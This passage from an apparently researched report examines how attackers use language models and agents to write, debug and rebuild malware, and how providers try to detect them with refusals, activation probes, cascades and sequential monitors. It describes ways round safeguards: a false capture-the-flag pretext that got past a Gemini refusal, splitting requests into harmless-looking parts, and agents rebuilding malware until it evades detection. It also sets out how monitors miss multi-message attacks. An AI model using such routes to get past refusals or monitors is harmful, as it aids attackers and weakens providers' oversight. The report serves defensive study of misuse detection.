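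Troubleshooting remained common in 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers most often used language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. The same edition reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and validate exploits for them. Google saw this as a sign of automation and thought the group could not practically have managed so many exploits without AI. It did not say where the exploits ran, so the case can't be confidently assigned to either form of the loop.

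The next edition, in September, included a Chinese espionage group that used a program to switch between models. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the group sent requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex to write exploits and debug errors. If its members switched in the middle of a problem, each provider would have received only some of the failures. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) adds BASIN CASTLE, a China-linked group that asked language models to troubleshoot problems during an intrusion. An error message from that stage may come from a victim's computer instead of the attacker's test machine, and could reveal the victim's identity to the provider.

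By November, Google was paying more attention to agents. It described systems in which an agent generates an exploit, tests it and adjusts to the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

### What refusals achieved

OpenAI reported that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests across its October 2025 malware cases. The Russian-speaking operator's refused requests included ones for an exploit and a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The operator switched to asking for harmless-looking components, an example of decomposition.

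Having to ask for components made the operator's task harder, because the operator still had to decide which components the malware needed, assemble them and work out why the result failed. A person with detailed knowledge of Windows could probably do that, while a beginner might not know what to ask for. Refusals may therefore obstruct unskilled users more than skilled ones. The ransomware seller does not fit this argument well, because the seller had a product to sell even though Anthropic believed they lacked the skills to make it. Anthropic did not say whether Claude had refused any of the seller's requests.

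Some users got past a refusal by giving an innocent reason for their request. A user linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer that had already been compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. When the user claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, where participants attack practice systems, Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the user appeared to learn from this and began many later prompts with the same claim. Google noted that the questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Refusing all such questions would therefore deny help to many legitimate users.

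Refusals worked better against UNC795, at least for its most obvious requests. The group's activity triggered Google's safety systems, and Gemini refused to help it create tools that broke the company's rules. But Google Threat Intelligence Group said UNC795 relied heavily on the model throughout its attacks. UNC795 could still get help with troubleshooting and research, which are hard to refuse without also refusing ordinary programmers.

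A refused request can be useful to the provider as evidence. If someone asks for a keylogger, is refused, and then spends an hour debugging code that captures keystrokes, the first request makes the purpose of the later ones much clearer. Google mentions safety responses in several cases that ended with disabled accounts, but does not say whether those responses brought the accounts to its attention.

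The reports also lack the figures needed to measure the effect of refusals: how many requests the models refused, how many similar requests they answered, and how many users gave up after the first refusal. A user who gave up would probably have left too little evidence to become a case study.

### Did the models add new capabilities?

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the October operator capabilities beyond those available from several public sources. It reached similar conclusions about the Korean- and Chinese-language clusters. These findings compare what the models provided with what anyone could find publicly, which may be quite different from what a particular user could have done alone.

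If every technique in the ransomware seller's product was already public, the model would have provided nothing novel by OpenAI's standard, even though it had enabled the seller to offer ransomware they could not otherwise have made. Anthropic emphasised the seller's dependence on the model and argued that AI had removed a technical barrier to this kind of crime.

Anthropic's conclusion is uncertain too. It inferred the seller's lack of skill from how the seller used Claude, but an expert who handed over all the coding to save time might leave a similar record. Basic mistakes and questions would help tell the two apart, but Anthropic did not publish the seller's prompts.

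A test for novelty also doesn't measure speed. OpenAI noted that users in the Chinese-language cluster wanted to revise routine code faster. If a model cuts the time someone needs to fix a program from a week to an afternoon, the program may be no more advanced, but the attacker can use it sooner and has time to build another.

These judgements also reflect only what the companies had seen at the time. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities. Three months later, it reported that criminals had planned large-scale use of a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them discover the flaw and write the exploit.

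The evidence of AI use came from the finished code, which contained an unusual number of explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. The case is good evidence that AI can contribute to a new exploit, but Google had no transcript showing how many attempts the exploit took or what a monitor would have seen.

### The limits of threat reports as evidence

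The subjects a company selects change from one report to the next. OpenAI's February 2026 report contains case studies of scams and influence operations but none of malware development. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts that supported influence operations. These two reports are not evidence that people had stopped debugging malware with ChatGPT.

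It's also risky to generalise from one company's users to another's, because attackers may choose a provider for its price, the countries it serves or the requests its models refuse. Anthropic suggested that its case studies probably reflected behaviour across all the most advanced models. That may be right, but cases from Claude alone can't establish it. In June 2025, OpenAI described itself as only one part of the world of AI and welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic for showing more of it.

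Providers rarely explain how they found a user. Of the seven OpenAI and Anthropic cases above, only three include a stated means of detection: ScopeCreep, the developer found with Clio, and the North Korean group. The companies have good reason to withhold this information, since a precise description would help other users avoid detection. In several cases the provider saw someone repeatedly revise malicious code, but it never said that the repetition had alerted it to the user, so the central question of whether providers detect the iteration itself remains unanswered. Investigators may have noticed the repetition only after something else led them to the account.

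OpenAI came closest to addressing this when it said that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging interactions in isolation. It did not specify which patterns it uses. They could be debugging loops, but they could equally be sign-ups from related addresses or mixtures of phishing and coding requests.

The reports also give little information about how long detection took. The ransomware seller had been active on forums since at least January 2025, and Anthropic published the case in August without giving the date of the ban. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic stopped the seller after a few failed versions or after months of successful work. That difference may matter as much to someone evaluating a monitor as whether it caught the seller at all.

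Assessments of harm often depend on what users typed. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI acknowledged that its main evidence for the number of victims of a romance scam was the scammers' own messages, whose claims it could not verify. A malware author may likewise exaggerate, or report a failure that never happened. The best-supported cases have evidence from elsewhere, such as the ScopeCreep samples on VirusTotal or the email address that a member of the Chinese-language cluster had reportedly used for phishing. Such evidence is more likely to exist for users who were careless or already known to other investigators.

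Published cases probably also overrepresent less skilled users who depend on the model, because someone who needs help with every error leaves a much longer record than an experienced author who asks for one correction and finishes the work alone. The reports don't include counts of the malicious users the provider missed or the lawful users the same methods flagged, so they can't show how large this imbalance is.

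## Agents that write, test and rewrite malicious code

When an agent runs the code, the provider sees the failures in the tool output but receives fewer messages from the user. A user who sets a goal once and leaves the agent to work reveals less about the program's purpose than one who reports each failure in a chat.

An agent can also make attempts much faster than a person. If writing and testing a revision takes five minutes, an agent working without a break makes 96 attempts in eight hours, while a person who carries the code to another machine every half hour makes 16. A provider that reviews flagged sessions the next morning might catch the person partway through, but the agent may well have finished by then.

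Tool output also contains many trivial failures. An agent may look for a file in the wrong folder or try a command that isn't installed, then correct itself in the next step. A detector that counted these as failing runs would find long failure streaks in many sessions. To avoid this, a detector would have to count only runs of the program under development.

In September 2026, Anthropic described two groups whose agents wrote and tested malicious code in this way. It labels such groups GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number.

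### Rebuilding malware after each detection

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considered its findings consistent with public reporting that linked the operation to the group Midnight Blizzard. According to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, the US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

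The group's tools included a credential stealer, a kit for attacking phones and two families of Windows implants, which give an attacker continuing access to a computer. AI agents monitored whether security products detected these tools, and rebuilt any detected tool until it evaded them. The group then put the new version on disposable servers for victims' computers to download.

People still chose the targets. In the group's phishing work, the human operator mainly stepped in to revise "skills", which are files of reusable instructions that tell Claude Code how to do a particular job.

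Anthropic did not publish the transcripts, so their contents can only be inferred. The most revealing part would be the success test, with a result showing that a security product had recognised a file, followed by an edit to that file and another check. The commands that moved finished malware to a server would probably include the server's address. The skills could also be useful, because an agent has to read these instructions to follow them, and the purpose of the work may be clearer in them than in any single request.

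The timing of the failures would also be unusual. A working program normally keeps working until something around it changes, such as the operating system or a code library it depends on. This malware stopped serving its purpose whenever a security company learned to recognise it. A provider that could follow the code for several weeks would see a finished program repaired repeatedly, each time because it had been detected. Similarity between versions might be less helpful, since disguising a program can change many of its lines without changing what it does.

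How much of this reached Anthropic depends on where the checks took place. If a separate script consulted the security products and called Claude only after a detection, the transcript would include the detections but not the checks the malware passed. Anthropic said the group used AI for the monitoring and Claude to modify and redeploy the detected files, but did not explain how the group connected the two. Another provider may also hold part of the record. Microsoft thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for help with its investigation, without saying what either had contributed.

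### Did the group outpace its defenders?

Attackers used to have to rebuild their malware by hand each time security companies released a new detection. Anthropic argued that AI has shifted the burden to defenders, because capable attackers can now get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

Anthropic qualified this claim with the words "at least in theory". Elsewhere it limited the danger to defences that rely on "static detections alone". A static detection recognises a file from its contents without running it. The simplest kind uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. Other security products watch what a program does, such as reading saved passwords and sending them to an unfamiliar server. Malware that is rewritten but still does these things is harder to hide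 from such products. Anthropic did not say which kinds of detection the rebuilt malware escaped.

It also did not publish any measurements of the loop. Comparing the group's speed with the defenders' would require knowing how long a rebuild took and how long the new version then stayed undetected.

Microsoft's observations of the same operation from the victims' side support part of Anthropic's account. Microsoft saw the group "rapidly iterating" on its main Windows implant. Comments in the credential stealer's code referred to Microsoft's detection signatures, the patterns its products use to recognise malware, and explained why the author had chosen particular ways around them. These comments make it quite likely that detections prompted at least some of the revisions. Microsoft also thought the consistent style of the code and comments might indicate AI help.

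Microsoft also found that the group's control panel included a form for building new versions of the implant, with settings that made the finished files differ. An operator could use it to produce a new build without using a model, so the number of versions in circulation is a poor measure of how often an agent rewrote the code.

The credential stealer also stopped Windows' built-in antivirus from receiving new signatures on infected computers. Rebuilding the malware protects the next copy the group sends out, but new signatures can still detect a copy already on a victim's machine until someone replaces it. The group seems to have blocked the updates because it expected defenders to develop those signatures.

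ReversingLabs, which sells malware detection, says it identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft had described the operation nearly six weeks before Anthropic did, so ReversingLabs may not have recognised it unaided. The company also reports that it received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches the rest of the malware, within 25 days. All five had different hashes, but a method for comparing similar files sorted them into two variants of the code. A defender who blocked exact hashes would have had to respond five times, compared with twice for one who could recognise each variant.

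ReversingLabs agreed that a model lets an operator rebuild malware far more often, but said its data could not show whether AI had produced these builds. One build every five days is slow for an automated loop, although the group may have made many more that ReversingLabs never received. The evidence shows that frequent rebuilding defeats defences tied to exact files, but not that GTG-20006 stayed ahead of defenders overall. Anthropic gives good reason to think that agents reduce the effort of rebuilding.

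### Searching for flaws and writing exploits

In the second case, a group called GTG-10007 used agents to look for vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive security job at a Chinese company. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and ran several lines of work in parallel. Some of its vulnerability research continued while the operators were away.

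Its agents did a lot of analysis before there was any code to debug. The workflow loaded a product's firmware (the software built into a device) or another compiled program into a decompiler, which converts compiled code back into something a programmer can read. An agent then made thousands of calls to the decompiler to trace how the parts of the program fitted together. It used what it found, a knowledge base from earlier work and existing proof-of-concept exploits to form hypotheses about where the product might be vulnerable.

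The debugging loop began only then. The workflow wrote exploit code for a hypothesis, ran it against a laboratory copy of the product and edited it until it worked. The finished exploit went into the operators' private collection.

One workflow worked continuously on network appliances and produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-day findings in a month. Anthropic did not say how many proved to be real and previously unknown. It did report that the group's research on a major security product yielded several unknown vulnerabilities, which the group validated in its own laboratory. The group also obtained working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. The monthly total alone doesn't measure how much the agents helped, because there is no figure for what the same people could have found in a month without Claude.

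Anthropic reported that long runs of decompiler calls dominated the tool use in the transcripts. The rest of their content has to be inferred. A failing run would be an exploit that did not work on the laboratory copy, and the tool output would probably contain the result. But when a hypothesis was wrong, the agent would move on to another and write new code, which would reset the count of consecutive failures. A detector that follows successive versions of one file would therefore find many short loops, with no obvious sign that they belonged to one long search.

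Lawful vulnerability researchers work in the same way, so detecting the whole search would not have been enough to establish what the group intended. The evidence of harm came from a separate workflow, in which the group tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations. If those attempts took place in other sessions, a monitor limited to the laboratory work would have missed them. Attackers don't always split their work this way. A hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 built a test laboratory and debugged an exploit in a single session.

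### Malware that sends its own prompts

Some malware sends prompts to a hosted model while it is running, so no person needs to type them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first examples in November 2025 and described others in February and May 2026.

| Malware | Model | What the program asks for | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PROMPTFLUX** | Gemini | New versions of its own code | Experimental |
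| **PROMPTSTEAL** | An open Qwen model, through the hosting company Hugging Face | Commands that collect system information and documents | Used against Ukraine |
| **HONESTCUE** | Gemini | Code that fetches and runs another program | Probably a proof of concept |
| **PROMPTSPY** | Gemini | The next tap or swipe on an Android phone | Not found in any app on Google Play |

PROMPTFLUX comes closest to rewriting itself. The malware contained an API key, the credential that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it to send Gemini a fixed prompt for code that antivirus software would not recognise. The prompt specified code without explanation so that the program could use the response without anyone reading it. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development, partly because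 its author had disabled some unfinished features, and that it could not yet compromise a victim's device.

An hourly rewrite differs from a debugging loop because the program would request a new version on schedule, whether or not a security product had detected the old one. Google also described no test of whether the new version worked, so there would be no failed runs or error messages to look for. GTG-20006's agents, by contrast, rebuilt malware in response to a detection and could check the result.

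Google did not publish logs of these requests, but the code suggests that the same instructions would arrive at regular intervals, day and night, with no follow-up questions. One copy running without interruption would send 24 requests a day. If 100 infected computers did this with the same key, the provider would receive 2,400 a day from many network addresses. This pattern alone would not be suspicious, because plenty of lawful software also sends a fixed prompt on a schedule from many places. Providers could recognize PROMPTFLUX by its prompt, which is an open request for help evading antivirus software.

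HONESTCUE's prompts are much harder to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that people would be unlikely to consider the prompt malicious without the context of the malware. The prompts ask for a short program that downloads a file and runs it, which ordinary installers and updaters also do. One prompt in the samples asks only for a program that displays a greeting, perhaps because the developer was testing the connection.

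The signs of actual debugging came from the malware files. Google found small, successive changes across many HONESTCUE samples that a single user had submitted to VirusTotal, possibly to test them against antivirus products. Graziano and colleagues had looked for this kind of behaviour in sandbox uploads years earlier. A provider examining only HONESTCUE's requests to Gemini could easily miss the debugging, because the developer could revise the surrounding program without changing the prompt.

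PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google observed querying a model in a live operation. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program disguised itself as an image generator and, in the background, ran commands the model generated without checking them. It probably used stolen access tokens, which would have made its requests appear to come from the tokens' owners.

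PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, responds to the results of its actions. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, receives an instruction to tap or swipe, carries it out and can then send the next screen. This loop resembles a coding agent's, but it operates a phone instead of repairing code. Each request would contain the same built-in instructions and a different screen, possibly with some of the victim's private information.

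If malware depends on a hosted model and every copy uses the same API key, the provider can cut off all the copies by disabling that key. PROMPTSPY's developers seem to have expected this. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they can send the malware a new key through their command-and-control server without reinstalling it. Blocking requests that contain the malware's built-in instructions might therefore work for longer than disabling a key.

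### Evidence from a finished exploit

For the zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred the use of AI from the finished Python script and cited no usage logs. Besides the comments and the invented severity score, the script had detailed help menus and a tidy, textbook-like layout.

Google also pointed to the type of flaw. The script let an attacker with a valid username and password bypass the second login check, known as two-factor authentication, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring this check. Automated testing tools mainly search for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they may overlook a logic error like this one. Google argued that the most advanced language models are good at finding such errors because they can compare what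 the code does with what its developer apparently intended.

The evidence that a model helped write the script is fairly strong, but it's less clear that a model found the flaw. A person could have noticed the contradiction while reading the code, then asked a model to write the script. Google had high confidence that AI supported both steps, and may have evidence it did not publish, but the features it described are consistent with either a person or a model finding the flaw.

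If the criminals used a hosted model, its provider might be able to search its stored traffic to find out how many attempts the script took, but no provider would have a record if they ran an open model on their own computer. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw, and believes finding the exploit early may have prevented its use.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new. Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 well-documented account bans from March 2025 to March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques.

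Of the accounts, 67.3% used Claude to develop malware, 64.7% to disguise files or information, and 54.9% to find ways to weaken security software.

The total of 13,873 actions probably doesn't include repetitions. It averages 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique about once per account. If they did, someone who rebuilt a program 200 times would have the same single entry for malware development as someone who wrote it once. The study would then show how common malware development was among these accounts, but not how much of it involved debugging loops.

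Guru and colleagues scored the accounts' risk from 0 to 100. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, though the researchers acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also found that use of Claude to develop attack tools and other capabilities fell by 12%, while its use for account discovery, the search for valid accounts inside a compromised system, rose by 8.9%. This suggests a real move towards live attacks, although a change in what Anthropic's detectors looked for could have had the same effect.

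Anthropic has not published the figures that would help settle this, such as the total amount of misuse it detects. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that the September report omitted these figures, though security experts had otherwise largely praised it.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), accounting for roughly 7% of the variation in risk. The number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A model can supply techniques that its user has never learned, so using many techniques no longer indicates expertise.

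The stage of the attack was more informative. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others in the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may result from the scoring method, since the researchers rated individual techniques as well as accounts.

In the study, accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which is little evidence that using an agent is itself a sign of greater danger. Similarly, Anthropic reported in September that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Agents let an attacker do more work at lower cost, but the harm still depends on the target and what the attacker does there.

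Anthropic expects the stage of an attack to become a weaker signal of risk as more users move into live operations, and it considers scaffolding a more lasting signal. Scaffolding is the code and tools that someone builds around a model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. The group behind GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used.

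Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect such use, including signals for long sequences of autonomous steps and for an AI choosing where to go next in an attack. Ordinary coding agents also take many steps without asking, so a signal based on autonomy alone would flag much lawful programming.

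## Monitoring a single conversation as it unfolds

A warning sign is most useful while the session is still running, because the provider can then withhold the next reply. To act in time, a monitor has to repeatedly process some part of the conversation, calculate a suspicion score and flag the session if the score passes a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in how much of the session they process and how much compute that takes.

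### From single messages to whole transcripts

The simplest monitor is a classifier that scores each message separately. It reads each message only once, so it uses little compute, and it can catch an explicit request for ransomware. It does much worse with a message such as "it still crashes on the second file", which could come from someone writing a credential stealer or a backup tool.

A transcript judge is a language model that reads the whole conversation so far. It is usually instructed to give a short explanation and a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. It is a stateful monitor, which means it uses evidence from earlier messages in later judgements. For example, it can connect a complaint about a crash with a request, made twenty messages earlier, to hide the program from the computer's owner.

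The judge uses a lot of compute because it rereads the whole conversation after every message. Suppose a session has 40 messages of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A classifier that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while the judge processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000. Doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the judge's total, which matters for coding agents that make hundreds of tool calls.

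A probe avoids this second reading. While a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which represent what the model has computed about the text up to that point. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the basic version, which averages a score over all the tokens:

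score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here, n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer of the model, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The probe adds a learned constant, b, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b))

If p is above the threshold, the monitor flags the input.

Averaging works badly when a small amount of harmful text sits inside a long prompt. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 8 each and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.91, so the prompt looks harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead looks at every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

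score = highest value, over all positions t, of Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

The value vⱼ is the token's score and aⱼ is a weight for its importance, both calculated from the activations. In the example, the stretch with the ten suspicious tokens scores 8 however long the rest of the prompt is. The actual probe has ten sets of these learned weights.

The model already computes the activations to answer the user, so the provider pays only for the probe's small calculation. Checking every request with a second model of similar capability could double the provider's costs. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

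A cascade combines the two. The probe scores everything, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

| Probe's score | Result |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat as harmless |
| Between the thresholds | Ask the language model |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat as malicious |

This saves money because the probe classifies most requests with high confidence. But an attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the language model, so the cascade can't correct that mistake.

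### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples, including only 41 attacks spread over several messages. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

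They then tested the probes on kinds of input unlike the training data. The table compares the basic averaging probe, the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless input wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
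| Security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations over several messages | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations over several messages | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by an AI model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

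Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The averaging probe had missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The new design solved most of this problem without training on long prompts, which had made another design 22 times as expensive to train.

The row for multi-message conversations is the most relevant to debugging loops. In these conversations, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another probe missed only 5.41% of these attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations. The percentages suggest that there were only about 61 harmless conversations, so the figures for them are imprecise. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not fully address multi-message conversations or jailbreaks.

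The classifiers look better on overall error rate, at 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are weighted averages, not the share of inputs each classifier got wrong, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a service on which attacks are rare, but a probe can miss many attacks and still have a low overall error rate.

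A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. But the margins of error were wide, and many of the differences between set-ups may be due to chance. The paper also gives two figures for the share of requests sent to Flash, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The lower figure fits the stated saving better if the requests were of similar length.

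Google has used the findings in probes that now run on Gemini products. The published error rates come from test data, so the probes may perform differently on live traffic. The tests also covered only the model's inputs and did not examine whether a monitor could stop an answer or an agent's run partway through.

### What other developers report

Researchers at Anthropic had already combined probes with language models. According to Kramár and colleagues, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade kept most of a language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone. A later Anthropic design uses activations from every layer of the model, while Google's uses activations from only one. Kramár and colleagues did not compare the two designs.

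They also cite the system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in which the developers describe each model's risks and safeguards, as evidence that monitoring is now standard for the most capable models. The cards show that the monitors exist, but a provider's customers and regulators would also need to know how many attacks the monitors miss.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that its safeguards therefore have to cover malicious users. In a safety overview of the same model, OpenAI reported safer responses than from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request, as in many debugging loops. This comparison covers the model's own responses and does not give the recall or false-positive rate of a separate monitor.

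### Monitors for requests split into harmless parts

Researchers have also built monitors for decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen et al., 2025) proposes a monitor that keeps a list of user messages and tool results, leaving out the model's replies. Each time a message or result arrives, the monitor adds it to the list and estimates the probability that the whole list serves a harmful goal.

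Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks divided into ordinary-looking steps. They found that inserting unrelated harmless requests between the steps made the attacks harder to recognise, and that cheap models could still monitor well. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, re-tested nine of Chen and colleagues' prompts with newer models. With Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, the simplest prompt caught 94.4% of the harmful tasks while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless ones. Four prompts that included worked examples could not meet the 10% limit because they gave too many harmless sessions the highest possible score.

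TRACE weighs a lawful and a malicious explanation before each reply. Miah and colleagues trained this reasoning into the model that answers the user, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so that model decides whether to refuse, without a separate monitor. It rates the conversation from 1 to 5, then answers at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3 and refuses at 4 or 5.

The training data included 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers cut each adversarial conversation off after every user message and labelled each shortened version, so that the model would learn to judge a conversation before it was complete. During training, they penalized the model twice as heavily for underestimating the risk by one point as for overestimating it by the same amount.

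TRACE looks for eleven signs of manipulation, including gradual escalation, task splitting, claims of authority and fictional framing. None of them involves repeated failures or revisions of the same code. A malware author who just describes each bug, without trying to persuade the model, might show few of these signs.

### Detecting harm and detecting it in time

Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested whether monitors flag harm at the right moment as well as whether they flag it at all. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work:

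| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Tasks split into steps, half harmful and half harmless | 1,165 |
| Harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Harmful tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Tasks in which a tool result contains a malicious instruction | 2,828 |

The last group tests prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The split tasks came from DecomposedHarm, which contains only the users' requests, so Gemma 4 was used to generate the agent's replies and made-up tool results.

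The researchers defined a harm window for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the overall harmful goal. In their notation:

W = [E, O_exec]

E is the message with the first harmful commitment. O is the message in which the agent commits to the final goal, and O_exec is the first tool call at or after O. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window. An earlier flag may interrupt work that is still harmless, and a later one comes after the damage.

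For example, in one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email in message 14 and commits to sending it in message 25. It collects the passwords that victims send back and logs in to their company's system. It commits to emailing stolen financial information to the attacker in message 67 and does so in message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. It doesn't start at message 14 because the email had not been sent and so had not harmed anyone.

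Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 based on prompts and three on guard models, which are ready-made safety classifiers. The table gives results for five of them with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The two middle columns show results with the false-positive rate capped at 10%.

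| What the monitor does | AUC, split tasks | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag in the harm window | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Reads everything and judges the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
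| Extracts suspicious quotes and scores only those | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |
| Uses Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 |

Most of these monitors work very well on split tasks by the usual measures. But even the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag inside the harm window in only about half of the harmful sessions. The monitor with the highest AUC did so in one out of six.

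The injection results show the advantage of judging the agent's actions. Every transcript in that group contains a malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the content of the conversation can't separate the harmless transcripts from the harmful ones, because both contain the instruction. A content monitor could have the same problem with malware, since a session in which an analyst studies a malicious file also contains malicious code.

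Nearly all of the badly timed flags were too early. The researchers read 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, and in one case nothing before the flag was harmful. Some counted as early only because the monitor that judges intent also scores the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it. When the researchers corrected for this, its timing was about as good as that of the monitor that judges the agent's actions.

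The harm from an early flag depends on how the provider responds. A provider that blocks the account may be acting on very little evidence, but if the flag only leads to closer monitoring, an early warning about a malicious user is useful. The low timing scores are therefore a stronger argument against automatic blocking than against monitoring in general.

In other respects the results are probably too optimistic. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same harmless transcripts they used for testing. When they used separate data to set the thresholds, the share of well-timed flags on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for a busy service, where nearly all sessions are lawful. At 2%, five of the six pairings of Gemma's three main monitors with the two attack types had no usable threshold.

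Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors often flag harm that never happens. With most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of sessions in which the agent refused at the point where the window opens in the harmful transcript. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want them as evidence of the user's purpose.

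The timing results depend on where the window opens, which is partly a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful commitment in the split tasks. When a second model labelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 27. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful, not when it happened.

### When does the window open in a debugging session?

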